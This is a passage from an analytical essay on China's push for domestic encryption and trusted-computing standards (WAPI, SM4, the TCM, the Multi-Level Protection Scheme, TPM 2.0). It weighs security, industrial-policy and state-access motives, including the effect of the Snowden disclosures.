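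China's encryption regulator published SMS4 in January 2006, while the ballot was under way and too late to remove the objection. *The SM4 Blockcipher Algorithm And Its Modes Of Operations* (Tse and Wong, 2018) dates the cipher's first publication to the 2003 standard, but that is hard to reconcile with the official secrecy or with the complaints of ISO's members. The regulator later renamed the cipher SM4, and the current standard for the Trusted Cryptography Module uses it.

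Foreign cryptographers could now look for weaknesses. SMS4 scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. *Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis of Reduced SMS4 Block Cipher* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on versions with up to 22 rounds. Attacks on reduced versions show how much safety margin a cipher has, and these did not reach the full 32 rounds.

The publication of SMS4 is evidence against the state-access explanation. If the Chinese authorities had been relying on a hidden weakness in the cipher, they would have risked exposure and embarrassment by inviting foreign experts to examine it. They might have trusted that nobody would find the weakness, and publishing a cipher does not show who controls the authentication servers or whether a given chip implements the cipher as published. But the police had little need for a weak cipher, because WAPI encrypts only the radio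 link. The traffic is readable again at the access point, and the police could ask the network's operator for it.

Updegrove originally attributed the dispute to patent royalties. He later came to believe that China's standards policy was also meant to help the government watch its citizens. His main example, a Chinese standard for surveillance video, shows that the police took an interest in some standards but reveals little about WAPI.

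### The return of WAPI in phones

In December 2005, while the ISO ballot was still open, three Chinese ministries also instructed public buyers to give priority to domestic wireless technology. China argued that this was permissible because it had made no WTO commitments on government purchasing. If security were the motive, we would expect a rule limited to public buyers, but we would also expect China to start with that rule, and it had first tried to cover every laptop in the country.

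The pressure on phones was less visible. The ministry that approves mobile phones for sale had not allowed models with wireless networking, so foreign makers disabled Wi-Fi in the phones they sold in China. Analysts gave two reasons in IT World Canada's *China pushes WAPI in mobile phones*, published in 2009. One was that the ministry wanted to support WAPI. The other, which had nothing to do with encryption, was that Wi-Fi let customers make calls and go online without paying the state-owned carriers.

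In 2009 the ministry began to approve phones with Wi-Fi, but only if they also supported WAPI. According to a WTO committee paper, ministry officials told their American counterparts about this requirement that September and said it was not in any written or published measure. Two state-owned carriers, China Mobile and China Telecom, also began to require WAPI in all the wireless equipment they bought. Apple's first official iPhones in China went on sale without working Wi-Fi. By the spring of 2010 a Chinese regulator had approved the radio frequencies for a new model that supported WAPI, according to MacRumors' *Apple Continues to Make Progress on Chinese Wi-Fi-Capable iPhone* (2010).

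| Part of the demand | Late 2003 | End of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Covered all wireless equipment on sale in China | China had suspended it indefinitely |
| Deadline | 1 December 2003, then 1 June 2004 | None |
| Cipher | State secret | Public since 2006 |
| Licensing | Only through listed Chinese companies | Foreign phone makers sold their own WAPI models |
| National standard | WAPI | WAPI, with 802.11i still rejected |
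| Pressure to adopt | A published decree | Purchasing preferences and an unwritten condition for approving phones |

An unwritten condition was harder for American officials to attack than a decree. Foreign companies also had less reason to fight it, because they could keep selling phones in China and offer Wi-Fi on them again. A Motorola researcher told China Daily (2010) that adding WAPI to a phone was cheap and needed only a software update.

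The phone rule did almost nothing for security. Chinese laptop users in 2009 still connected almost universally over Wi-Fi, and a phone that does the same gains no protection from a second protocol it never uses. An unused protocol would not help the police read messages either. A weak form of industrial policy explains the rule better. The rule didn't move phone sales to Chinese companies, but it put WAPI into millions of devices and created a market for the Chinese firms that had invested in it. Officials may also have wanted to avoid admitting that the project had failed.

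### Which explanation fits best

Security is a credible reason for starting the project in 2001, but industrial policy explains more of what the government did with it from 2003. The strongest evidence is the licensing terms, which made foreign suppliers depend on their Chinese competitors. A government worried only about eavesdroppers had no reason to do that. State access has the least support of the three motives.

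China's retreat in April 2004 and its later revival of the demand also fit the industrial-policy prediction, but they are weaker evidence. A government that was really worried about insecure networks might also have backed down then, because its suppliers were about to leave and it had no usable product of its own.

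## The Chinese trusted module and the protection scheme, 2006 to 2015

The agency that kept WAPI's cipher secret also controlled the sale of root-of-trust chips in China. Its powers came from State Council Order 273 of October 1999. According to Conventus Law (2019), the order treated commercial encryption as a state secret and put its research, production, sale and use under special controls. Anyone importing or exporting an encryption product needed a licence from the regulator, which later became the State Cryptographic Administration.

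Read literally, the order could have covered almost every computer and phone on sale. A survey of encryption laws (Koops 2013, *People's Republic of China*) cites a "clarification letter" that US businesses in China received in March 2000. The letter limited licensing to products whose core function is encryption, which exempted Windows, web browsers and mobile phones. It was less clear whether a chip that uses keys to identify a machine was an encryption product, and two American companies lost a dispute over that question in 2006.

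### The ban on foreign TPMs

*Industriepolitische Auswirkungen von sicheren IT-Plattformen auf Basis der „Trusted Computing“ (TC) Technologie* (Büllingen, Stamm and colleagues, 2008), a study for the German economics ministry, traces China's interest in roots of trust to Intel's Pentium III processor of 1999. Each Pentium III had an identifier that others could check over the internet. According to the study, the Chinese government and military responded by physically disconnecting their computers from the internet, and in the following years China excluded Intel and Microsoft from public contracts worth several billion dollars. The study cites no document for either measure, so their scale is uncertain. But the identifier did exist, and it gave Chinese officials a reason to worry about American chips fourteen years before Snowden's disclosures.

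In April 2006 Chinese officials announced that Hewlett-Packard and Dell were selling computers in China with foreign-made TPMs, probably in breach of the encryption rules. The companies replied that the chip only identified users and could not encrypt data. Chinese academics and market researchers rejected this and called for tighter regulation, arguing that such products threatened the national industry. The regulator ruled that a TPM was a commercial encryption product, and both companies stopped selling computers that contained one. In March 2007 new rules barred Chinese users from using foreign encryption products.

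Chinese TPMs had just reached the market. Jetway, a Wuhan company, presented its first in mid-2004, and Lenovo and the security firm Sinosun followed in 2005. This timing fits the industrial-policy explanation, under which China would make demands once a Chinese product was ready to sell. It does not rule out a security motive, because a ban in 2003 would have left Chinese buyers without any TPM. The complaint about harm to industry is harder to explain on security grounds, although it came from outside the government.

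The regulator licensed only those three companies to sell TPMs. Büllingen and colleagues attribute the small number mainly to its desire for control, but they also report the view that three sellers were enough for competition among chipmakers. Sony and the Taiwanese company ASUS soon offered computers in China with Sinosun's chip, which conformed to version 1.2 of the Trusted Computing Group's specification. The regulator itself tested Chinese chips against that specification, so at this stage it cared more about who made the chip than about whose algorithms it ran. That priority fits both a fear of backdoors in the circuit and a desire to win business for Chinese chipmakers.

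### A module with Chinese algorithms

Chinese companies disagreed about how far to depart from the foreign design. Lenovo, which had taken over parts of IBM's business and was expanding abroad, wanted its trusted computers to work with foreign products. Jetway set out to redevelop everything from the hardware to the applications, and its chip was incompatible with the TPM. The Chinese military took an interest, but Büllingen and colleagues knew of no company that used it.

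The China Trusted Computing Group, founded in January 2005, brought together about 120 companies, universities and public bodies. It failed to agree on a binding timetable for standards, partly because some members wanted international compatibility and others wanted a purely national root of trust. Experts told Büllingen's team that the group probably stepped up its work after the Hewlett-Packard and Dell affair of 2006. China issued its specification for the TCM in December 2007, according to the US Embassy in Beijing.

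The TCM does the same job as the TPM and differs from the TPM of that time mainly in its algorithms. The TPM 1.2 standard, ISO/IEC (2009), gives the chip a dedicated engine for the SHA-1 hash. The published TCM standard, the State Cryptographic Administration's *GM/T 0011-2012* (2012), requires SM2 and SM3 instead, and Code of China's translation also refers to SM4 and to a certificate format based on SM2.

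| Task | TPM 1.2 | TCM |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a report | RSA, typically with a 2,048-bit key | SM2, on a 256-bit elliptic curve |
| Fingerprinting software | SHA-1, 160 bits long | SM3, 256 bits long |
| Encrypting data with a shared key | No cipher that outside software could rely on | SM4, with a 128-bit key |

There was a good technical reason to replace SHA-1, and anyone designing a security chip in 2007 should have avoided it. Finding two files with the same fingerprint by trial and error takes about 2^(n/2) attempts against a hash of n bits, which is 2^80 for SHA-1 and 2^128 for SM3. In 2005 the Chinese cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun and two colleagues described a method that needed only about 2^69 steps for SHA-1, roughly 2,000 times fewer.

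But SHA-256, an American hash with the same length as SM3, had been public since 2001, so the weakness of SHA-1 was a reason to change hashes but not to design a Chinese one. Officials would have reason to want a Chinese hash if they suspected that American agencies knew of a flaw in American algorithms, or if they wanted to make foreign suppliers redesign their products. When the TCM specification appeared, foreign cryptographers could not evaluate its signature algorithm, SM2, because China did not publish the algorithm until 2010.

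The change of algorithm also broke compatibility. TPM 1.2 commands reserve exactly 20 bytes for a fingerprint, the size of a SHA-1 fingerprint, while an SM3 fingerprint needs 32. An operating system written for the TPM could not send its commands unchanged to a TCM, and a verifier that supported only RSA could not check the TCM's signature. A foreign computer maker that wanted to offer a root of trust everywhere would need one design for China and another for the rest of the world.

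### The Multi-Level Protection Scheme

The state was the main buyer of these machines. Büllingen and colleagues put the Chinese market for "secure" PCs in 2008 at about five million machines, worth some €800 million, with about 70% of demand from the public sector. The Ministry of Public Security could enlarge that market through the MLPS, which it ran with the secrecy and encryption authorities. DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, has published the founding texts: *Implementation Opinions Concerning the Information Security Multi-Level Protection System* (2004), the trial rules of January 2006, and the final version, *Management Rules for Multi-Level Protection of Information Security* (22 June 2007).

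The scheme grades a system by the harm that damage to it would cause. Under the Chinese text of the 2007 rules, the operator proposes the grade. A system is grade one if the damage would hurt only particular people or organisations, and grade two if it would hurt them seriously or cause some harm to social order or the public interest. Grade three begins where the harm to social order or the public interest is serious, or where there is any harm to national security. Grades four and five cover greater harm. Büllingen and colleagues report that the police inspected grade-three systems once a year and grade-four systems twice a year.

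Article 21 of the rules set conditions for security products used at grade three and above. The maker had to be a legal entity in China, funded or controlled by Chinese citizens, Chinese companies or the state. China had to own the intellectual property in the product's core technology and key components. The maker and its principal staff needed clean criminal records, and the maker had to declare that it had not deliberately left any vulnerabilities, backdoors or trojans in the product. Products on the national certification list also needed a certificate.

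Some of these conditions could do more for security than others. Requiring Chinese ownership helps somewhat, because a foreign government can order its own companies to cooperate with its spies. The declaration has almost no value as a technical safeguard, because a company that had planted a backdoor would sign it too, though it might make the company easier to punish. The intellectual-property condition is the hardest to justify on security grounds. Knowing who owns the patent on a firewall does not help an inspector determine whether it contains a backdoor, but the condition moves licence fees and expertise to Chinese firms.

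ECIPE's database of trade restrictions describes the rules as barring foreign products from systems at grade three and above. Article 21 is narrower, as it applies to security products such as firewalls and lets a bank keep its American processors. A "trusted" PC that the state-owned company Great Wall launched in August 2007 also had a foreign processor. Its other parts were Chinese, including a Sinosun TPM, and it ran an adapted version of Linux. A backdoor in the processor could have defeated much of the protection these provided. Büllingen and colleagues explain that Chinese planners gave processors a lower priority because domestic firms lagged furthest behind there. The foreign processor is poor evidence for either motive, because a government worried about spies would have had to make the same compromise as one promoting its industry.

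The scheme reached far beyond the military and the central government. The Ministry of Public Security's *Notice on Grading Nationally Important Information Systems* (2007) ordered operators to grade their systems between July and October that year. It covered telecoms and broadcasting networks, internet providers, data centres, and 26 other industries and branches of government. These included banks, railways, power, customs and diplomacy, but also culture, education, statistics and the post. Not every system in these sectors belonged in grade three, and the notice doesn't give the number that did.

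### Whether the scheme was about national security

Ahrens argues in *National Security and China's Information Security Standards* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2012) that the MLPS in practice protected a large part of Chinese industry from foreign competition. He accepts that some of the security claims may be valid, but objects that the rules appear to go beyond the normal meaning of national security in WTO law.

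The relevant exception, Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in matters of nuclear material, arms and military supplies, or in time of war or another emergency in international relations. A permanent peacetime rule about firewalls in railway offices doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. The definition of grade three strengthens Ahrens's case, since a system could qualify if damage to it would seriously harm social order or the public interest, even without any threat to national security.

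Ahrens proposed that China either restrict grade three to bodies with essential security functions or drop the domestic-content requirement at that grade. He also warned that a dispute could force the WTO to define the limits of its security exception, which members had long avoided testing. A WTO panel began to do so in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, ruling that it could review whether an emergency existed. That ruling makes it harder to argue that each government is the sole judge of its own security measures.

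In IGCC's *China and Cybersecurity* (2012), a University of California workshop report, the political scientist Richard Suttmeier says that information-security concerns drove the MLPS, but that commercial interests and a wish to develop Chinese innovation were mixed in. If so, the benefit to Chinese firms does not show that the security motive was a pretext. A foreign state can also attack a power grid or a payment system remotely in peacetime, which nobody drafting the 1947 trade agreement had reason to consider. Ahrens himself cites the American hearings on Huawei and ZTE as evidence that other countries face the same problem.

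This reply justifies covering banks and power companies. It is a much weaker justification for covering the ministries of culture and statistics, and it does not explain why a safe product must contain Chinese intellectual property. Ahrens's argument is therefore well supported on the scheme's breadth and product conditions, but it does not show that security was merely an excuse. The police inspections give some support to the state-access explanation, but checking a bank's defences once a year does not give an inspector a way to read its customers' data.

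### Compulsory certification, 2007 to 2010

A different agency, the Certification and Accreditation Administration, tried to control security products directly. In August 2007 it notified the WTO of compulsory testing for 13 types of product, including firewalls, secure routers, secure databases, smartcard operating systems and anti-spam software. China announced the scheme in early 2008, to take effect on 1 May 2009. It applied to every commercial sale, so a shop that needed a firewall would have had to buy a certified one.

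US Embassy Beijing recorded two weeks of talks about the scheme in May 2008. American companies said that no other market required compulsory testing on this scale. They objected that the tests relied on Chinese standards that foreigners had not helped to write, and that the laboratories were all affiliated with the government. They expected to have to make separate products for China. American officials cited estimates that such tests usually took 4 to 24 months and cost $80,000 to $350,000. China Business Review reported a wider worry that Chinese compulsory certification might expose foreign companies' designs to Chinese rivals, because many laboratories appeared to have close ties with Chinese manufacturers.

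Source code was the most sensitive issue. The Chinese side said it would review the code of products above a certain security level, and compared this with Common Criteria, an international evaluation system that does the same. The American negotiator, Timothy Wineland, accepted that governments ask for some source code when they buy for national security, but objected to extending this to ordinary commerce. The encryption regulator wanted its own test for four of the product types, which would also require source code.

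The regulator's director then told Wineland that the products could use foreign algorithms if the algorithms were public and passed the test, but she did not offer to give up the source-code review. A regulator motivated by security would be expected to put the review first, because inspection can reveal a backdoor, while requiring Chinese algorithms mainly burdens foreign suppliers. The offer is only modest evidence of that motive, because source code is also useful to competitors, and to police or spy agencies looking for weaknesses to exploit. She was also describing guidelines that the regulator had not yet published.

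The United States aimed to keep the dispute technical for as long as China held back the final regulations. Wineland warned that publishing them with a fixed start date would make the dispute political, as had happened over WAPI. The European Union had already supported the American objections at the WTO in March 2008, and Wineland briefed Japanese officials in Tokyo. In 2009 China postponed the start by a year, to May 2010, and limited the requirement to government purchases.

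Domestic opposition probably contributed alongside foreign pressure. Jimmy Goodrich of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade group, told the workshop behind the IGCC report that the certification agency was a newcomer to information security. China's security agencies each ran their own certification scheme, and the new agency's attempt to unify them met opposition both in China and abroad. The MLPS had a stronger sponsor, the police ministry, and survived the same period with its conditions intact.

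The narrower rule was easier to defend, because a government has an obvious security interest in the firewalls it buys for its own offices. The retreat was also limited. In March 2008 nine Chinese agencies had already restricted government purchases of encryption products for national-security uses to an approved catalogue. China gave up its claim over private buyers but kept control over the purchases that mattered most for security, as the security explanation predicts. The original scheme's attempt to cover every buyer fits industrial policy better.

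### TPM 2.0 and the international vote

Engineers got around the incompatibility between the TPM and the TCM in TPM 2.0, the successor to TPM 1.2, by no longer building one set of algorithms into the standard. Each algorithm has a code number, and each fingerprint is labelled with the code of the hash that produced it. The chip updates its registers by the same rule as before, but it can now use SHA-256, SM3 or any other hash it supports. It can also keep separate sets of registers for different hashes, so a server whose firmware supports both could record the same start-up in SHA-256 for an American verifier and in SM3 for a Chinese one. An operating system can use the same commands in either case.

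Chinese companies belonged to the Trusted Computing Group, which wrote the standard. Lenovo was on its board by 2008, and Sinosun was also a member. Foreign companies had no such access to Chinese standards bodies. In early 2009, after American protests, China restored their right to vote on national standards committees if the committee's chair approved. Three years later, Goodrich still described TC260, the committee for security standards, as closed to foreign participants.

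The support for Chinese algorithms came before the Snowden disclosures of June 2013. Slashdot's *New Trusted HW Standard For Windows 8 To Support Chinese Crypto*, a reader's post from October 2012, noted it in the newly released specification. By then the encryption rules were thirteen years old, the ban on foreign TPMs was more than five years old, and the MLPS had reached most of the state. Only the international ballot on TPM 2.0 was still to come. Snowden's disclosures may have made China less willing to compromise, but they cannot have caused the original demand for a Chinese root of trust.

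China voted for TPM 2.0. When the standard passed in June 2015 as ISO/IEC 11889:2015, the Trusted Computing Group listed China among the 23 countries that had approved it, along with Russia and the United States. It is uncertain whether China had changed its position. The Trusted Computing Group (2009) did not list national votes when it announced the earlier version, TPM 1.2, and that version could have passed without China's support because a standard needed approval from only 75% of the national bodies voting (ISO/IEC, 2009).

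Germany was not on the list of approving countries. The German standards body, DIN (2014), asked in its comments on the draft that the proposal be withdrawn. It complained that a TPM 2.0 chip was on by default, that the owner could not switch it off completely, and that some of its keys were outside the owner's control. DIN feared that German government computers could end up "under alien control". Germany is an American ally, and it had a commercial reason to support the standard because Infineon, one of the leading TPM makers, is based there. Its objection shows that a government can distrust a foreign-designed root of trust even when it has no industry to protect from it.

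Germany's DIN, however, wanted the owner of each device to control the chip, whoever had made it. China accepted a standard that, by DIN's account, weakened this control, as long as the standard allowed Chinese algorithms. That fits a government that worries more about foreign control than about owners' rights. The state-access explanation would also predict it, although nothing suggests that Chinese officials voted for that reason.

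The standard specifies how a chip responds to commands, but not who designs the circuit, which factory makes it or whose root key certifies it. DIN also pointed out that many commands were optional, so very different chips could comply. One TPM 2.0 chip might support SM2 and another might not, and a verifier without SM2 could not check a report signed with it. The compromise therefore settled which algorithms a chip could use but left open whose chip or keys either side would trust.

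China kept its restrictions on the chip itself. ICMC's *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), presented in Washington just over four months after the Trusted Computing Group announced the vote, lists TPM chips among the products that needed a certificate from the encryption regulator. It also says that nobody could lawfully sell or use foreign encryption products in China. Computer makers and Microsoft gained from the compromise because they could support one set of commands worldwide and fit a Chinese chip for the Chinese market. Foreign chipmakers gained little, even if they added the SM algorithms.

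Cooperation on the standard still continued. In May 2016 the Trusted Computing Group and TC260's trusted-computing group held a conference in Beijing. The programme, *International Trusted Computing and Cloud Security Summit* (2016), includes a talk by the Chinese chipmaker Nationz on support for SM algorithms in TPM 2.0, and another on using TPM 2.0 with a Chinese operating system. Infineon and AMD also sent speakers. The Trusted Computing Group (2016) announced that Huawei had joined its board that month. A further edition of the standard reached the draft stage in July 2026, and national bodies are now considering it, according to ISO/IEC (2026).

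China later relaxed the general ban. In December 2017 the State Cryptographic Administration's *Decision on Repealing and Amending Certain Administrative Rules* abolished the 2005 rules on selling encryption products and the 2007 rules on using them. But a barrier remained for sensitive systems. Fu, Zhou and Tan, in a legal analysis on a Shanghai government website, write that networks at MLPS grade three and above still have to meet testing and certification requirements, which foreign products may fail because their algorithms do not match Chinese standards.

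## The Snowden disclosures: what changed in 2013 and what did not

In June 2013 the *Guardian* published the first of the secret documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the NSA. China's demand for its own root of trust was already several years old, so the disclosures could explain why it grew afterwards but not why it began. Some of the disclosures concerned hardware, but they revealed less about backdoors in products sold to China than some Chinese commentators concluded.

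### What the documents revealed about hardware

Under a programme called PRISM, the NSA collected users' data from American internet companies. Liu Jinghua, a former colonel in the Chinese army, took the Snowden documents to mean that nearly all the big companies in China "were actually collaborating with the American intelligence agencies" (quoted in Tan, Dallas and colleagues, *Driven to Self-Reliance*, 2025). PRISM was not evidence that any company had altered the chips or software it sold in China, but his worry had some basis, because a government that can order a company to hand over data might also order it to sign a hostile firmware update.

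The NSA tampered with hardware after it had left the factory. In *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal article partly published in May 2014, an NSA manager describes how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers, took them to a secret location, installed "beacon implants" and sent them on to the customer. The only customer the manager names is Syria's telecoms operator, and the article does not mention China. Several months after delivery, an implant in the Syrian operator's equipment contacted the NSA, which then collected call records from a Syrian mobile network it had not penetrated before.

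Schneier (2015) reports in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* that photographs showed NSA staff opening a Cisco box and that Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. Cisco wrote in *Customer Recommendations* that the document gave no details of specific Cisco products or implant techniques and disclosed no new vulnerabilities. If manufacturers had been giving the NSA backdoors, the agency would have had less need to intercept their parcels, so the interceptions are weak evidence against the manufacturers' complicity. That would not reassure a Chinese buyer much, since the equipment arrives compromised whether or not the manufacturer helped.

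Snowden also provided evidence that the NSA was spying on China. He said it had hacked Chinese mobile phone companies to collect millions of text messages, attacked servers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and broken into computers at the Hong Kong headquarters of Pacnet, a company with more than 46,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. His documents listed the addresses of the computers and the dates of the attacks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Snowden reveals more US cyberspying details*. The newspaper reported that Chinese security experts had long suspected backdoors in foreign equipment, but it did not report that the NSA had used one in these attacks. It also reported that phone companies had already begun to rely less on foreign suppliers as Huawei, Datang and ZTE improved.

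The disclosure most relevant to roots of trust came only in March 2015, when The Intercept (2015) described a secret annual CIA-sponsored conference where researchers shared ways to defeat new security features. According to Motherboard's *US Spies Tried to Crack Microsoft Windows Encryption Too*, one group said in 2010 that it could extract the disk-encryption keys a TPM protects by measuring the chip's electromagnetic signals. The attacker must be close to the machine, and the method exploits a leak in the chip rather than a backdoor left by its maker. The Intercept also noted that the NSA and its British counterpart had broken into the networks of Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards, and stolen encryption keys in bulk. Spy agencies could steal endorsement keys in the same way from a TPM maker that generates them at the factory, without the maker's cooperation.

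Other Snowden documents gave China a better argument for its own algorithms. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Suspicion fell on Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator approved by the American standards institute NIST. Within days, NIST advised against using it. Nobody has shown a comparable weakness in SHA-256, the American hash function most similar to China's SM3, but officials who already distrusted American algorithms now had a specific example to cite.

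A Chinese root of trust would have protected against only some of these methods. The judgements below are inferences from how each one works.

| Method | Would a Chinese root of trust have helped? |
|---|---|
| Collecting data from internet companies | No, but storing the data with a Chinese company might |
| Adding implants in transit | Partly, because a start-up check could catch altered firmware, but an honest American chip could do the same |
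| Breaking into Chinese networks | Seldom, because attestation does not remove flaws from approved software |
| Reading keys from a chip's signals | Only if the Chinese chip leaked less |
| Stealing keys from the manufacturer | Only if the Chinese manufacturer guarded them better |
| Weakening an American algorithm | Yes, if the Chinese replacement was sound |

### A study of 482,220 newspaper articles

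Tan, Dallas, Farrell and Newman argue that the disclosures were a "knowledge shock", an unexpected event that reveals a risk a government had underrated. Chinese agencies had disagreed about foreign technology. The state planning commission and the army emphasised the security risks, while the commerce and foreign ministries emphasised the benefits of trade. On this theory, leaders can use a shock as a clear example of the danger to bring the agencies into line.

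To test the theory, Tan and colleagues collected 482,220 articles published in more than 650 Chinese newspapers between January 2005 and December 2021. Each had "innovation", "science and technology" or "technology" in its title. The paper rounds the total up to "over half a million", which Farrell corrected in *Why China is going it alone on technology*, a post in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. They chose official newspapers because party and government bodies control them, and because some, such as the Central Party School's *Study Times*, are aimed at officials. They then measured how common two groups of terms were each month.

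| Theme | Search terms | Expected trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology security | Information security, network security, data sovereignty | Snowden's disclosures, from June 2013 to about May 2014 | A sharp rise, and a higher level from then on |
| Decoupling | Chokepoint, self-reliance, indigenous research, technological independence and strengthening | The US ban on sales to ZTE, April 2018 | A steep rise that began the same month |

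Before the disclosures, specialist security newspapers used security terms more than other newspapers did. Afterwards the terms became more common in general, economic and technology newspapers too, which the researchers interpret as the state bringing its agencies into agreement. Some articles cited Snowden directly. In July 2013 *Government Procurement Information*, a newspaper under the finance ministry, argued that China should escape the influence of foreign companies by encouraging domestic network and software firms to do more research, a position that industrial policy alone could also explain.

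The second shock, which was unrelated to spying, came when the United States barred ZTE, a partly state-owned maker of telecoms equipment, from buying American chips because it had breached an agreement with the US government over sanctions violations. The ban threatened ZTE's survival. Decoupling language rose again in May 2019, when the United States added Huawei to its export blacklist. Use of the terms "international cooperation" and "external liberalization" levelled off from 2018 and then declined.

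The Snowden disclosures gave China a reason to want chips that foreign agencies could not tamper with. After the ZTE ban, it also had reason to want a supply that foreign governments could not cut off. This second aim is harder to achieve, because US export rules can also block chips made outside the United States with American technology. To remove the risk entirely, China would have to make the chips itself, using tools the United States does not control.

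Tan and colleagues also checked whether policy changed along with the language by counting documents from the Communist Party's Central Committee, the national legislature and the State Council. Documents mentioning "network security" became more common after 2013, and those mentioning "chokepoint" or a "whole-of-nation system" (a state-coordinated research effort) became more common after 2018. The 2016 national informatisation strategy used "network security" 27 times.

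The study's last test compares President Xi Jinping's speeches before and after the disclosures. Early in his term he called for Chinese innovation and control of core technologies but did not mention network or information security. He also supported foreign cooperation, and on 4 March 2013 he urged a science meeting to expand technological exchanges with other countries. That August, nine months after becoming party leader, he told a conference on propaganda that PRISM and XKeyscore, another NSA surveillance system, showed that American abilities exceeded what people had imagined. He mentioned network and information security regularly in later speeches.

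### How far the evidence goes

State newspapers show what officials were told to say. They are useful for studying coordination, because a government trying to unite its agencies would probably repeat one message across many newspapers. But they cannot show whether the leaders were frightened by the disclosures or were using them to justify a policy they already wanted. A government that mainly wanted sales for Chinese firms would have had good reason to publish the same articles.

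Farrell acknowledges that the result is "correlation, not causation". He also dates the jump in security language to late 2013, several months after the first disclosures, which leaves more room for other causes. The choice of search terms may make both changes look more sudden than they were. A research assistant picked the terms by reading *People's Daily* articles and noting those that stood out, and a term may stand out because it has recently become a slogan. But this method of selection would not explain when either rise began, and the abrupt rise in April 2018 is especially hard to attribute to anything except ZTE.

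The count of policy documents is weaker evidence than the newspaper measure. For 2013 it uses only the term "network security", but the founding texts of the MLPS referred to "information security", so some of the increase could reflect a change of vocabulary. The newspaper measure largely avoids this problem because it includes both terms. The count also leaves out documents from ministries and regulators, including the MLPS rules and the trusted-module standard, so it misses much of what China had done before Snowden.

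Xi's rise to power is the main rival explanation. Tan and colleagues reject it because security language did not increase when he took over the party in November 2012, and because he did not treat network security as a priority in his early speeches. This evidence makes an immediate effect unlikely, but a new leader may need time to change policy, and the first disclosures came only seven months after his appointment. The speeches are also hard to compare, because he gave the March one to scientists and the August one to propaganda officials. Tan and colleagues accept that his emphasis on national rejuvenation interacted with the shocks.

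The August speech also suggests that Xi feared subversion more than tampered hardware. He accused "anti-Chinese forces in the West" of trying to bring China down through the internet, and linked the struggle online to the country's ideological and political security. *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics* (Wang 2025) argues that Snowden's disclosures aggravated a much older fear of foreign subversion, and that Chinese leaders responded by taking direct control of data flows within China and across its borders. Wang, who works at China Foreign Affairs University in Beijing, regards the policy as defensive but also concludes that it gave the government privileged access to data and helped it monitor society. The disclosures could therefore strengthen the motive for state access as well as the motive for security.

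### What officials say at home and abroad

Chinese officials would have less reason to emphasise security to one another if it were only an excuse to give foreign trade negotiators. *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (Doshi, de la Bruyère and colleagues, 2021) compares what officials tell foreign and domestic audiences. It relies mainly on diplomatic statements and remarks by foreign ministry spokespeople for the foreign messaging, and on speeches and articles by Xi and other senior figures, along with dozens of journals linked to the party, government and army, for the domestic messaging.

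China's messages at home and abroad differ sharply. In 2016 Xi told a domestic audience that foreign control of core technology was China's "biggest hidden danger", and that the country could not obtain such technology through the market. In 2020 the foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said that restrictions on Huawei violated market principles, and called national security a "lame excuse". The phrase "cyber great power", Xi's term for China's ambition in this field, appears in the titles of almost all his major domestic speeches on the subject since 2014, but foreign ministry spokespeople used it once in six years.

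The statements contrast partly because Hua was defending a Chinese company's exports, while Xi was discussing China's dependence on imports. A government can sincerely want to sell equipment abroad while fearing what it buys. The domestic statements were also public, since the state news agency published Xi's 2016 speech in full. Brookings, the Washington think tank that published the study, lists the US State Department among its funders. That is a reason to check how the researchers selected the quotations, though it does not make them less accurate.

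The study makes it less likely that security was purely a pretext for trade restrictions. It does not separate security from industrial policy, because Chinese leaders tend to combine the two. In 2014 Xi described cybersecurity and the spread of information technology as "two wings of one body". In 2016 he said that research on core technologies should produce marketable goods and industrial strength as well as scientific papers.

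Xi's 2016 speech also left room for foreign products. He said China would not reject any new technology, but would decide which to import and adapt and which to develop itself, after considering whether they were "secure and controllable". Chen Zhaoxiong, a deputy minister of industry and information technology, took a narrower view in 2019, writing that China had to build a secure and controllable system through indigenous innovation. This may have been because, as an industry official, he had an institutional reason to favour Chinese suppliers, or because the ZTE ban had since made relying on foreign ones more dangerous.

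### Whether Snowden created, widened or united the demand

China had been enforcing its demand for a Chinese root of trust for years before the Snowden disclosures. *China's conception of cyber sovereignty* (Creemers, 2020) traces some of China's measures to assert control over its networks to the early 2000s and finds that they intensified from 2013.

The case that the Snowden disclosures widened China's push for domestic technology is fairly strong. Earlier rules covered encryption and security products but left foreign companies in control of most ordinary computing. A party journal estimated in 2014 that foreign companies supplied 82% of China's servers, 95.6% of its operating systems and 91.7% of its databases, according to Creemers. After 2013 Chinese regulators paid more attention to these products, including in the bank technology rules that followed. In 2014 China excluded Windows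 8 from government systems. Creemers attributes that decision to Microsoft's plan to end support for Windows XP, which most Chinese computers still used. Fear of depending on a foreign supplier was therefore shaping policy, along with fear of espionage, four years before the ZTE ban.

The best-supported claim is that the disclosures helped unite China's agencies. The police, the state security ministry, the industry ministry, the army, and the encryption and secrecy regulators had shared responsibility for network security and often competed. On 27 February 2014 China announced a Central Leading Group for Cybersecurity and Informatization, chaired by Xi. In an article Tan and colleagues cite, Segal wrote at the time that the group could resolve "stand-offs between competing groups". That September an industry ministry official said that the disclosures had raised the importance of network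 security, and presented the new group as a result of this.

An official's statement that the disclosures led to the group is better evidence than timing alone, but Xi might have created it anyway, since he also made major changes to the rest of China's national security apparatus. If disclosures did prompt the move, it was those about PRISM and operations against China. The documents on intercepted shipments and the TPM came out later, so China reorganised its policy before the public had seen the most direct evidence of attacks on hardware.

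The new group also changed the position of foreign negotiators. In the dispute over compulsory certification a few years earlier, rivalry between Chinese agencies had probably helped foreign companies win a narrower rule. Once agencies answered to a group under Xi, they would find it harder to block one another's demands. But a promise from the leadership would be more reliable, because the group could require the police and the encryption regulator to keep it.

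## The bank technology rules and the counter-terrorism law of 2015

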